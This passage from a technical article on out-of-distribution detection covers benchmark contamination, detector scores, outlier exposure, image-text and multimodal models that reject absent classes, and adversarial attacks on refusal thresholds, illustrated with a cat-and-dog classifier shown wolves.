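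They also looked for the opposite error, low label uncertainty on unfamiliar pictures. Textures is a collection of photos sorted by pattern, and on its "striped" category every logit-based score they tried did about as well as guessing. But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the striped photos often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. High confidence on a zebra photo is correct, which weakens the example.

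Their broader comparison covers 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar pictures, and does not depend on the striped photos. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for three other logit-based scores. Textures contributed to these averages, but the models generally did even worse on ImageNet-OOD, which its makers checked by hand for ImageNet objects. On ImageNet-OOD, a confidence threshold accepted 77.4% of pictures with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14, a much larger transformer trained on internet-scale data.

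Since logits are computed from features, a detector might do better by using the features directly. To estimate the best possible result, Li, Lu and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier, on the features of both ImageNet pictures and unfamiliar pictures, with each picture labeled as one or the other. A real detector never gets labels for the unfamiliar pictures. The oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. Even with ViT-G/14, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

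The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear oracle might find differences that a linear one misses. Ordinary detectors usually do much worse than even the linear oracle, and the researchers attribute much of that gap to irrelevant features. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best separated the two groups, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photos. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar things will turn up therefore can't choose the right directions in advance.

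### What pretraining changes

A score can be useful in practice even if it measures the wrong quantity. Defenders of detectors can cite Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on NINCO, a collection of 64 categories that are not ImageNet classes. With the ViT-B-384 transformer, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted an average of 27.5% of the pictures in each NINCO category while rejecting only 5% of pictures from familiar categories. Without the pretraining, it accepted 60.0% of the NINCO pictures.

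This fits the missing-feature explanation, because pretraining on many classes encourages a network to learn many more features. Li, Lu and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally helps, but they deny that it solves the underlying problem. The standard thousand-class ImageNet includes several kinds of wolf and many dog breeds, so a cat-and-dog classifier built from a network pretrained on it starts with features learned for telling wolves from dogs. Later training on only cats and dogs may weaken those features.

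A detector can fail to use a feature that a network can learn, as happened with photos of the Galápagos fur seal. The same Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of these photos, and the network often confused the seals with sea lions. Yet a transformer that outputs the larger ImageNet's labels classified 92% of the photos as "fur seal" and only 6% as "sea lion".

Pretraining can also make a test too easy if the "unfamiliar" categories were in the pretraining data. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more on the NINCO categories that overlap with the larger ImageNet, and noticed no substantial difference. Li, Lu and colleagues, however, saw a rapid jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet. The two findings are compatible because ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from the larger ImageNet, while most NINCO pictures come from elsewhere. Training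 on the test pictures themselves is probably a bigger advantage than training on other pictures of the same things.

It isn't clear how much of this benefit extends to robust classifiers. *RobustBench* found that extra training data could improve OOD detection after standard training but did not bring similar improvements after robust training. Randomized smoothing may be an exception, since its base classifier can be an ordinary pretrained network.

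### Test sets that contained familiar objects

A test of unfamiliar categories is fair only if its pictures show nothing from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each collection that researchers commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share that showed an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | What it contains | Pictures showing an ImageNet class |
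|---|---|---|
| Places | Landscapes and other scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Textures | Photos sorted by pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other classes from the larger ImageNet | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photos, checked by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 2.5% |

Some categories overlapped with ImageNet by definition. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other pictures, a familiar object appeared by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife.

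Contamination makes good detectors score worse than they should. Suppose a perfect detector accepts 95% of pictures that contain an ImageNet object and rejects all others. Since 59.5% of the Places pictures contain an ImageNet object, its measured FPR95 there would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%. One contaminated photo showed a flying fox hanging in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and this was counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which was counted as a success.

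Removing such pictures also widened the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over confidence as a detection score. On the cleaned part of Species, a transformer's FPR95 fell by 33.2 percentage points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points with confidence.

To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at all 5,879 pictures themselves. Because a thousand classes are hard to keep in mind, they displayed a classifier's top five predictions next to each picture. They removed every picture in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, along with doubtful cases and pictures that did not show the intended category, such as photos of animal tracks. They also interpreted class names broadly. For example, ImageNet's orangutan class gives both the scientific name of the Bornean species and the plain name "orangutan", so they did not treat a Sumatran orangutan as unfamiliar.

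Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found related problems in test sets built from class names. ImageNet-O included "pastry dough" although ImageNet has a class for dough. Other classes have different names but overlapping pictures, such as "violin" and "viola", or "scuba diver" and "aqualung", the breathing apparatus that nearly every scuba diver wears. The researchers removed such classes and kept 637, with 31,807 pictures.

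ImageNet-OOD also excludes every class under "organism", because the hierarchy of names for living things was unreliable. It therefore has no animal categories, and a good result on it is weak evidence of how a classifier handles wolves. NINCO is more relevant, since it takes more than half of its categories from Species.

The style of the pictures can also distort a test. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ostrich photo that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The model's confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. But ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, rated the original photo as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, and the zoomed photo as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. If the unfamiliar pictures in a test come from a different camera or website, a detector can score well by responding to the difference in style.

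Some of the reported progress may come from detecting a change in image source rather than unfamiliar categories. On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet, the best of the newer detectors had an AUROC 5.5 points higher than plain confidence, averaged over 13 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the same source as the training pictures, the best improvement was less than one point. All 13 were convolutional networks trained on the standard thousand classes, so these results don't contradict the large gains that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured with a pretrained transformer.

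Detector developers have started to use the cleaner collections. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, along with ImageNet-20, whose 20 classes were chosen to resemble those in a ten-class training set.

### How to run the test

The tester begins with the written definition of each class and chooses unfamiliar categories at several distances from it. For a classifier of domestic cats and dogs, the nearest might be wolves, coyotes, foxes and wild cats, followed by bears and horses, and then chairs and cars. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2022) finds near categories by computing a closeness score between classes and picking the nearest CIFAR-100 class for each CIFAR-10 class. The tester should also add any category likely to turn up in use, whatever its score.

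The pictures of unfamiliar categories should come from the same kind of camera and setting as the ordinary test pictures. Comparing wolves photographed in snow with dogs photographed in living rooms would mostly test whether the detector responds to snow. If the network was pretrained, the tester should also check whether the pretraining data included these categories or even these pictures.

Next, a person looks at every picture and removes any that show a training class, even in the background, such as a wolf photo with a sheepdog at its edge. The tester can also give the task to a person to see how hard it is. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a test in which a volunteer was shown mixed pages of 20 CIFAR pictures and asked to click every picture that belonged to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If people can't tell the wolves from the dogs in small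 or blurred pictures, a poor result may be due to the pictures rather than the classifier.

The tester then sets the threshold using ordinary pictures, as in the noise test, and records how many pictures of each category the classifier accepts and which labels it gives them. For a certified classifier, it is also useful to report the share of wolves certified as "dog" at the radius used for certified accuracy. If a developer advertises 78% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, a user would want to know that 40% of wolves are also certified as dogs at that radius.

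As in the noise tests, an average can hide complete failures. The table shows the share of pictures that the pretrained ViT-B-384 accepted in each of six NINCO categories.

| Unfamiliar category | Accepted using confidence | Accepted using Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100% | 97.8% |
| Cat-faced spider | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Donut | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Caracal (a wild cat) | 79.0% | 53.0% |
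| High heels | 46.5% | 79.8% |
| French fries | 38.0% | 3.0% |
| Average of all 64 categories | 51.9% | 27.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance nearly halved the average, but it barely helped with fur seals and made the result for high heels much worse. It would therefore be a poor choice for a shoe shop despite its good average, so Bitterwolf and colleagues advise researchers to publish the result for every category. Their networks also confused donuts with bagels and quesadillas with burritos, which would surprise a person more than a confusion between two kinds of seal.

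NINCO categories average about 92 pictures each, so an acceptance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. This sample is large enough to identify a category that a detector nearly always accepts, but too small to rank two detectors that differ by a few points.

Averages over several test sets can also hide large differences between them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted an average of 38.1% of pictures across six test sets. The rate was 27.9% for Textures but 52.8% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, some very similar to those in CIFAR-10.

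### Wolves in CIFAR-100 and dogs in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-100 has a "wolf" class and CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class, so anyone can test the wolf problem with standard data. However, published results usually combine all of CIFAR-100's classes, and a search found no separate figure for distinguishing wolves from dogs.

The closest substitute is an experiment in *CSI* (2020), which trained a detector on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it on each of the other nine. The detector trained on dogs had an average AUROC of 93.4%. It separated dogs from trucks, ships, cars and aeroplanes with an AUROC of about 98%, from cats with 90.3% and from deer with 88.1%, but from horses with only 76.6%. Few people would have guessed that horses would be harder than cats to separate from dogs, so a tester should try several near categories, not just the one that seems most similar.

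The missing test would take little work. CIFAR-100 contains 600 pictures of wolves, and a tester can use all of them if the classifier was not trained or pretrained on CIFAR-100. With 600 pictures, the margin of error on the acceptance rate is at most about four percentage points. The tester would still need to check each picture by eye, because some wolves may look the same as huskies at 32 by 32 pixels.

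## Letting the classifier refuse

If the tests show that a classifier labels too many wolves or noise images, its developer can add a rule for refusing them. Most such rules are OOD detectors, with a score s(x) and a threshold τ:

answer if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise refuse.

Many scores use numbers that the network already produces, so the developer does not have to retrain a certified classifier. Its certificates stay valid, but they cover only the label, not the decision to answer.

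### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. It needs no extra data, but it measures doubt about which label applies, so it catches an unfamiliar object only if the classifier is undecided between its own classes.

The energy score uses the same logits:

s(x) = log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)).

This is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which the division removes. With two classes, it exceeds the larger logit by at most 0.69.

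| Picture | Dog logit | Cat logit | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | −1 | 95% | 2.05 |
| Wolf | 2 | −1 | 95% | 2.05 |
| Static | 3 | −2 | 99% | 3.01 |
| Picture with very low logits | −8 | −11 | 95% | −7.95 |

With an energy threshold of 0, the classifier would refuse the last picture, which a confidence threshold can't separate from the dog, but it would accept the wolf and the static. The training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so training doesn't directly require low logits on unfamiliar pictures. Many networks produce them anyway, but a developer has to test whether a particular network does.

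Another option is to train several networks and refuse when they disagree. Li, Lu and colleagues object that disagreement measures how much uncertainty the training data leave about how to tell cats from dogs. With unlimited photos of both, the networks would stop disagreeing, even though the classifier would still be shown just as many wolves. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, they used a statistical approximation to this kind of disagreement, and detection of unfamiliar categories got worse as they added training data.

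### Distances between features

Write h(x) for the network's features for picture x and μ_c for the average features of class c. The Mahalanobis distance then gives the score

s(x) = −min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how much the features of training pictures vary around their class averages. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has 0.1, and they vary independently. A picture that differs from the dog average by 1 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second gets a squared distance of 1² + 5² = 26. One that differs by 2 in the first feature alone gets only 4, although it is further away in a straight line.

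To compute the averages and Σ, the developer needs the labelled training pictures but no unfamiliar ones. The nearest-neighbour score needs the stored features of the training pictures themselves:

s(x) = −(distance from h(x) to its k-th nearest training picture).

Measuring the distance to individual training pictures helps when a class has separate clusters. If "dog" consisted of pugs and huskies, the class average might lie between them, where there are no dogs. An unfamiliar animal there could get a good Mahalanobis score, which is based on distance from the class average, but would still be far from every training picture.

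Both distances can catch pictures with unusual features even when the classifier is confident, but they can't catch a picture of a wolf whose features match a dog's. In the noise tests, one network's feature distances failed to flag any of the all-black images.

Confidence and the Mahalanobis score can fail on different pictures, so Li, Lu and colleagues put them on a common scale and added them. The sum helped some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, did not consistently beat the single scores either.

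### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer scores familiar pictures that the network did not train on and picks the value that 95% of them reach. With 2,000 pictures, this is about the hundredth-lowest score, and the share of new familiar pictures accepted will probably be between 94% and 96%. With only 100 pictures, that share could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%.

Setting the threshold this way requires no pictures of wolves, but measuring its effect does. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures show wolves and that the FPR95 for wolves is 60%. The classifier refuses 5% of the 990 familiar pictures, or about 50. It also refuses 4 of the wolves and labels the other 6. Someone who reviews the refusals must look at about 54 pictures to find 4 wolves. The table gives the expected numbers for other shares of wolves.

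| Wolves in 1,000 inputs | Familiar pictures refused | Wolves refused | Wolves labelled | Share of refusals that are wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 50 | 4 | 6 | 7% |
| 100 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 47% |
| 500 | 25 | 200 | 300 | 89% |

The detector is the same in every row, but it is more useful when there are more wolves. With 10 wolves, it prevents 4 wrong labels and causes about 50 needless refusals, so it is worth using only if a mislabelled wolf is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless refusal. With 100 wolves, a mislabelled wolf needs to be only slightly worse than a needless refusal. The number of needless refusals is slightly overstated, because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the refused cats and dogs.

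Distribution shift can make a classifier refuse more pictures of familiar classes. If fog lowers the scores, a threshold set on clear photos will refuse far more than 5% of the dogs in fog. Some researchers test for this with "full-spectrum" detection, which counts shifted pictures of familiar classes as in-distribution. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), for example, includes corrupted photos and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes among the pictures a detector should accept.

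An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar picture to raise its score. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) describe even the best current detectors as highly susceptible to such attacks.

### Training with outside pictures

Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about outside pictures, uses the loss

average loss on training pictures + α × average of −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K over outside pictures,

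where p₁ to p_K are the softmax shares and α sets the weight of the second part. With two classes, an outside picture that gets shares of 95% and 5% adds 1.52 to the average, while one that gets an even split adds 0.69, the lowest possible value. After training, the developer can use confidence as the score. Because the network has changed, the developer has to compute any certificates again.

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of most unfamiliar categories, but not of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the outside photos it adds to training. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and lowered it by more than 10% on pictures under distribution shift.

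The likely reason is that a network trained to be unsure about a wide range of pictures also becomes unsure about odd pictures of its own classes. A classifier trained with outlier exposure to reject wolves may also reject some dogs in fog. The experiment used one small network and one outside collection, so the size of the effect may differ for others. Hein and colleagues used noise instead of photos as the outliers, and their networks kept nearly the same error rate on ordinary test pictures.

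A more direct approach is to add an "anything else" class, with its own logit z_(K+1). Its share is

e^(z_(K+1)) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_(K+1))),

and the classifier refuses when this share is the largest. This removes softmax's inability to output "none of these". It also separates two cases that outlier exposure treats alike, since a blurred pet can still split its shares between "cat" and "dog" while a sofa goes to "anything else".

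A classifier can learn the extra class only from the examples it is given. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a cat-and-dog classifier whose extra class contains sofas and cars will probably still label a wolf "dog". If the developer expects wolves, adding wolf photos to the extra class is a good remedy, but it gives little protection against animals that nobody anticipated.

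### Why density models can prefer the wrong pictures

A density model estimates how likely the training source is to produce a given picture. The score is

s(x) = log p(x).

A model that estimates how likely a picture is needs only the training pictures, without labels. A low score should flag both wolves and static, but Li, Lu and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution pictures than to familiar ones.

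This can happen even when the model is perfect, because density is probability per unit of volume. A region can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is small enough. Suppose that a source produces pictures with 3,072 independent values, each from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

log p(x) = constant − (sum of the squared values)/2.

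For a typical picture from this source, the sum is about 3,072. For a picture with half the contrast, whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 768. The model therefore gives the low-contrast picture a density about 10^500 (e^1152) times higher, although the source almost never produces such a picture. A picture in which every value is 0 gets the highest density.

One response is to refuse pictures whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. This would catch the plain image. Li, Lu and colleagues reply that a "typical" picture can be defined in several ways, that these definitions lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

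They also argue that p(x) is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. In their simplest example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model scores inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model wrongly centred on −10 gets 92.1%. The correct model does worse because it gives low scores to familiar inputs far below 0, where there are hardly any unfamiliar ones, while the wrong model gives those inputs high scores.

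Real features behave similarly. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted a density model to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. With density models trained directly on photos of faces, a better fit did not consistently improve the detection of CIFAR-10 pictures. A modern diffusion model also failed when they used its training loss as the score.

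### How well detectors work now

OpenOOD is a standard set of tests for detectors. For ImageNet classifiers, its near-OOD collections are SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far-OOD collections are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares twelve detectors on these tests, using a small transformer called Swin-T. The table gives the FPR95 for four of the detectors, including VNS, the paper's own method.

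| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 60.9% | 49.3% | 57.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.4% | 59.3% | 31.9% | 39.7% | 39.6% | 51.6% |
| ASH | 95.7% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 96.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| VNS | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% | 42.9% | 25.7% | 39.2% |

A detector that ignored the picture and accepted 95% of all images would have an FPR95 of 95%. ASH, which alters the network's features before computing a score from the logits, did no better here, so a developer can't assume that a published detector will work on a different network. The nearest-neighbour score was much better than confidence on Textures but worse on SSB-hard, where the unfamiliar categories are close to ImageNet's own.

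Larger pretrained networks do much better. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the best detector's FPR95 for three of the classifiers.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | DINOv3-7B | EVA-02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
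| NINCO | 59.4% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 51.4% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one beforehand. For EVA-02-L, the best detector was a version of the Mahalanobis score on NINCO but a different method on ImageNet-OOD.

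Some of EVA-02-L's lead may also come from training on the test categories. It used the labels of the larger ImageNet, the source of both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard. DINOv3-7B, which did not use those labels, is far behind on these two sets but close on the others.

Li, Lu and colleagues reported a limit to what pretraining can achieve. They tested twelve models of increasing size, which learned features for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD extremely slowly. Even the largest had an "irreducible" error of over 5% (100% minus the oracle's AUROC). Rozumnyi and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.2% for EVA-02-L on the same collection, an error of 3.8%. The 5% limit therefore applies to one network's features and not to all networks, though the newer result is hard to interpret if EVA-02-L had already trained on the test categories.

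Fi-ImageNet-1k, the last row, consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that was originally labeled an electric ray. Three annotators checked the pictures, and more than half show a close relative of the class in their original label. Every combination of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors accepted at least 64.4% of the pictures.

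These pictures are unusually hard because people had already mistaken every one of them for an ImageNet class. They also come from the same source as the familiar pictures, so they don't differ in style. A wolf that people could mistake for a husky is more like these pictures than like the plants in iNaturalist, which EVA-02-L rejected almost perfectly.

### Giving the detector names for outside categories

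An image-text model such as CLIP learns from pictures with captions. It turns a picture into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another, so that the lists for a matching picture and text point in similar directions. To build a classifier, a developer only has to supply the class names. The developer can also supply names of things outside the classes, which an ordinary classifier cannot use.

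A method called NegLabel computes the similarity a(x, t) between picture x and each name t, then the share that goes to the class names:

a(x, t) = e^(cos(x, t)/0.01)

s(x) = (sum of a over class names) / (sum of a over class names and outside names).

Here cos(x, t) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Suppose a wolf photo has a cosine of 0.25 with "dog", 0.20 with "cat" and 0.27 with "wolf". With only the two class names, "dog" gets e²⁵/(e²⁵ + e²⁰), or 99%. If "wolf" is added as an outside name, the combined share of the two class names falls to 12%, and the classifier will refuse the photo at any reasonable threshold.

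The results depend on which outside names are used. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them on Fi-ImageNet-1k, using eight image-text models. The table's first row uses the best of seven scores based on class names alone.

| Outside names | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words, chosen to be far from the classes | 74.6% |
| 20 close relatives of each class, written by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
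| The true names of the unfamiliar things | 13.8% |

With the true names, the best model accepted only 6.0%. The models could therefore tell most of the unfamiliar things apart from the classes, and the main obstacle was knowing what to call them. For the developer of a cat-and-dog classifier, "wolf", "coyote" and "fox" are obvious names to add. But a test set built only from those three would make the classifier look better than it is, because it would leave out the animals the developer forgot.

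The dictionary words sometimes worked better than the close relatives. On iNaturalist plants, the classifier accepted 1.2% with the dictionary words and 40.4% with the close relatives. Using both lists gave the lowest average acceptance rate across 13 other collections, at 46.8%, but barely beat the dictionary words alone. The developer should also check the list of relatives against the written class definitions, because if GPT-5.4 supplies "husky" as a relative of "dog", the classifier will start to refuse huskies.

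Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, report that image-text models outperform established detectors that use images alone. Rozumnyi and colleagues found more mixed results. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the image-text models with generated names accepted 58.6% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 69.7% for the eight ordinary classifiers with their best detectors. On NINCO, the ordinary classifiers did better, accepting 27.9%, compared with 40.7% for image-text models with both lists of names.

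### Asking a multimodal model

Multimodal models such as Gemini and GPT can answer questions about pictures, so a developer might ask one whether a photo shows a cat, a dog or neither. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) calls the case where the right option is missing an "absent answer", and distinguishes it from the case where the options have nothing to do with the question. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) found that audio models struggled most when the right answer was missing but the other options were plausible, and did better when the options were unrelated to the question. A photo of a wolf is like the harder case if the only options are "cat" and "dog".

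In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the right answers from medical image questions and told models to write "none" if no option fitted. Nine open-weight models still chose an option on 96–100% of these questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 54%. The researchers switched off reasoning before the reply where they could, so these rates may overstate the problem.

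Reasoning helped a model reject wrong options in a test with videos. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, replaced the right option with "none of the above", which Qwen3-VL chose 17.4% of the time. When they told it to check each option step by step, the rate rose to 48.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9% and its answers became over a hundred times longer. On another set of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" 60.6% of the time and GPT-4o 31.0%. Without that option or any hint that the right answer might be missing, Gemini pointed out that it was missing in 1.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 1.0%.

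The prompt should therefore include "neither" as an option, but this can also make the model refuse needlessly. On text questions, Eltahir and colleagues compared telling the model it could write "none" with listing "none of these" as an option. With the listed option, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 12.0% of unanswerable questions instead of 27.8%, but its needless refusals rose from 14.4% to 27.0%. Part of the difference may come from the layout, since the version without the listed option combined the options of five questions into one list. A developer has to measure both rates, just as with a threshold.

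Whether a model refuses also depends on how the question is worded. "What breed is this dog?" has a false premise if the photo shows a wolf. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on such questions and scored each by averaging how often it refused and how well it explained why. On open questions, Gemma 4 26B scored 86.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.5. With multiple-choice options, the scores were 28.5, 5.3 and 14.3. In *VisionTrap*, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions about pictures, GPT-4o declined to answer 89.2% of one group of questions without options and 57.1% with them. General ability did not predict a model's *MMOOC* score, so a developer should test the particular model.

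This suggests asking an open question, such as "What animal is this?", and comparing the answer with the class list afterwards. Standard evaluations hide refusals when they make this comparison. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave models all thousand ImageNet class names, and the models sometimes named something not on the list. The researchers replaced each such answer with the most similar class name, which makes sense when every picture has a right class. They counted any answer as correct for the 4.3% of pictures that had no right class.

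If a cat-and-dog system did the same, it would turn the correct answer "wolf" into "dog". The developer should instead check the original answer against the written definition of each class, so that "husky" counts as a dog and the system refuses to classify "wolf".

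## Checking and certifying the refusal

A refusal rule is a classifier because it sorts pictures into accepted and refused, and it can be just as sensitive to small alterations as any other. Suppose the cat-and-dog system answers only when its confidence is at least 90%. It refuses a wolf photo that gets 85%, but a slightly altered copy might get 95% and the label "dog". An attacker can also alter a photo of a real dog to lower the system's confidence until it refuses the photo.

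The classifier's certificate does not rule out either attack. It guarantees that the label stays the same within the certified radius, but the confidence can still cross the threshold there. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, altered photos that showed no digit, and a robust digit classifier labeled them with high confidence. Developers therefore have to test the refusal rule with separate attacks, and for some rules they can also prove a limit on what any attack could achieve.

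### Attacks on the score

Several early defences for refusal rules looked sound because researchers had tested them with very small changes to the images, or had attacked the classifier's label instead of the score used to decide whether to refuse. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked the score with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and averaged the AUROC over eight out-of-distribution datasets.

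| Refusal rule | No attack | OOD pictures altered | Familiar pictures altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, confidence | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, confidence | 73.5% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| ALOE, adversarial training on familiar and outside pictures, confidence | 84.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% | 28.7% |
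| ATD, a separate in-or-out network | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

An AUROC of 17.2% is far worse than guessing. The third row is the most relevant to someone who already has a robust classifier. Adversarial training made the label harder to change, but the classifier's confidence still failed as a refusal score. When the attack altered both groups of pictures, every rule except the researchers' own, ATD, did worse than guessing.

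They also compared attacks on the label with attacks on the detector. For OSAD, an earlier defence, attacking the label cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%. Attacking the detector left accuracy at 77.7% but cut the AUROC to 54.4%. Good accuracy under attack therefore doesn't show that the refusal rule works under attack.

ATD trains its in-or-out network on features from an adversarially trained classifier. The network learns from altered familiar pictures, altered outside pictures and features made by a generator. ATD's results are much better than those of the other methods, even though the researchers attacked it for longer, but no proof guarantees them.

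### Smoothing the score

Plain confidence is still easy to attack. Stoica and colleagues altered OOD pictures to raise a CIFAR-10 network's confidence. The AUROC, averaged over six datasets, was 57.81% with changes of up to 2/255, 25.06% at 4/255 and 3.76% at 8/255.

The ROSS defence adds random noise to a picture 25 times, scores each noisy copy and starts from the median score. To raise the median, an attacker has to raise the scores of about half the copies, not just the score of one picture. With ROSS, the AUROC for confidence was 77.65% at an attack strength of 2/255, 69.98% at 4/255 and 52.65% at 8/255. The last figure is far above 3.76% but barely better than guessing, and the FPR95 at that strength was still 89.8%.

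The noise also makes unaltered pictures harder to tell apart. The table shows this for GEN, a score that uses all the softmax probabilities instead of only the largest.

| Strength of the added noise | AUROC, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

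A developer who expects only accidents should use little noise or none. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 for their main experiments, which scores 6.5 points lower on unaltered pictures than the weakest noise. The extra computing time is small (11.4 milliseconds per picture instead of 9.6) because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together.

The main attacks raised the original score and not the ROSS score. Another attack, aimed at ROSS and using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255, did slightly less damage. This is somewhat reassuring, but ROSS has no certificate.

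### Stable scores and unstable scores

ROSS also uses the spread of the noisy scores. Stoica and colleagues assume that a network behaves smoothly near familiar pictures and erratically elsewhere, so noise should change an OOD picture's score more. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. For scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, the median is 0.90 and the median absolute deviation is 0.05.

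The premise seems to contradict the results of the noise tests. Far enough from the data, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% and the certified radius grows too, as Franco, Lorenz and colleagues proved. Such inputs are about as stable as an input can be, so a rule that simply favoured stable inputs would rank them above images of real dogs.

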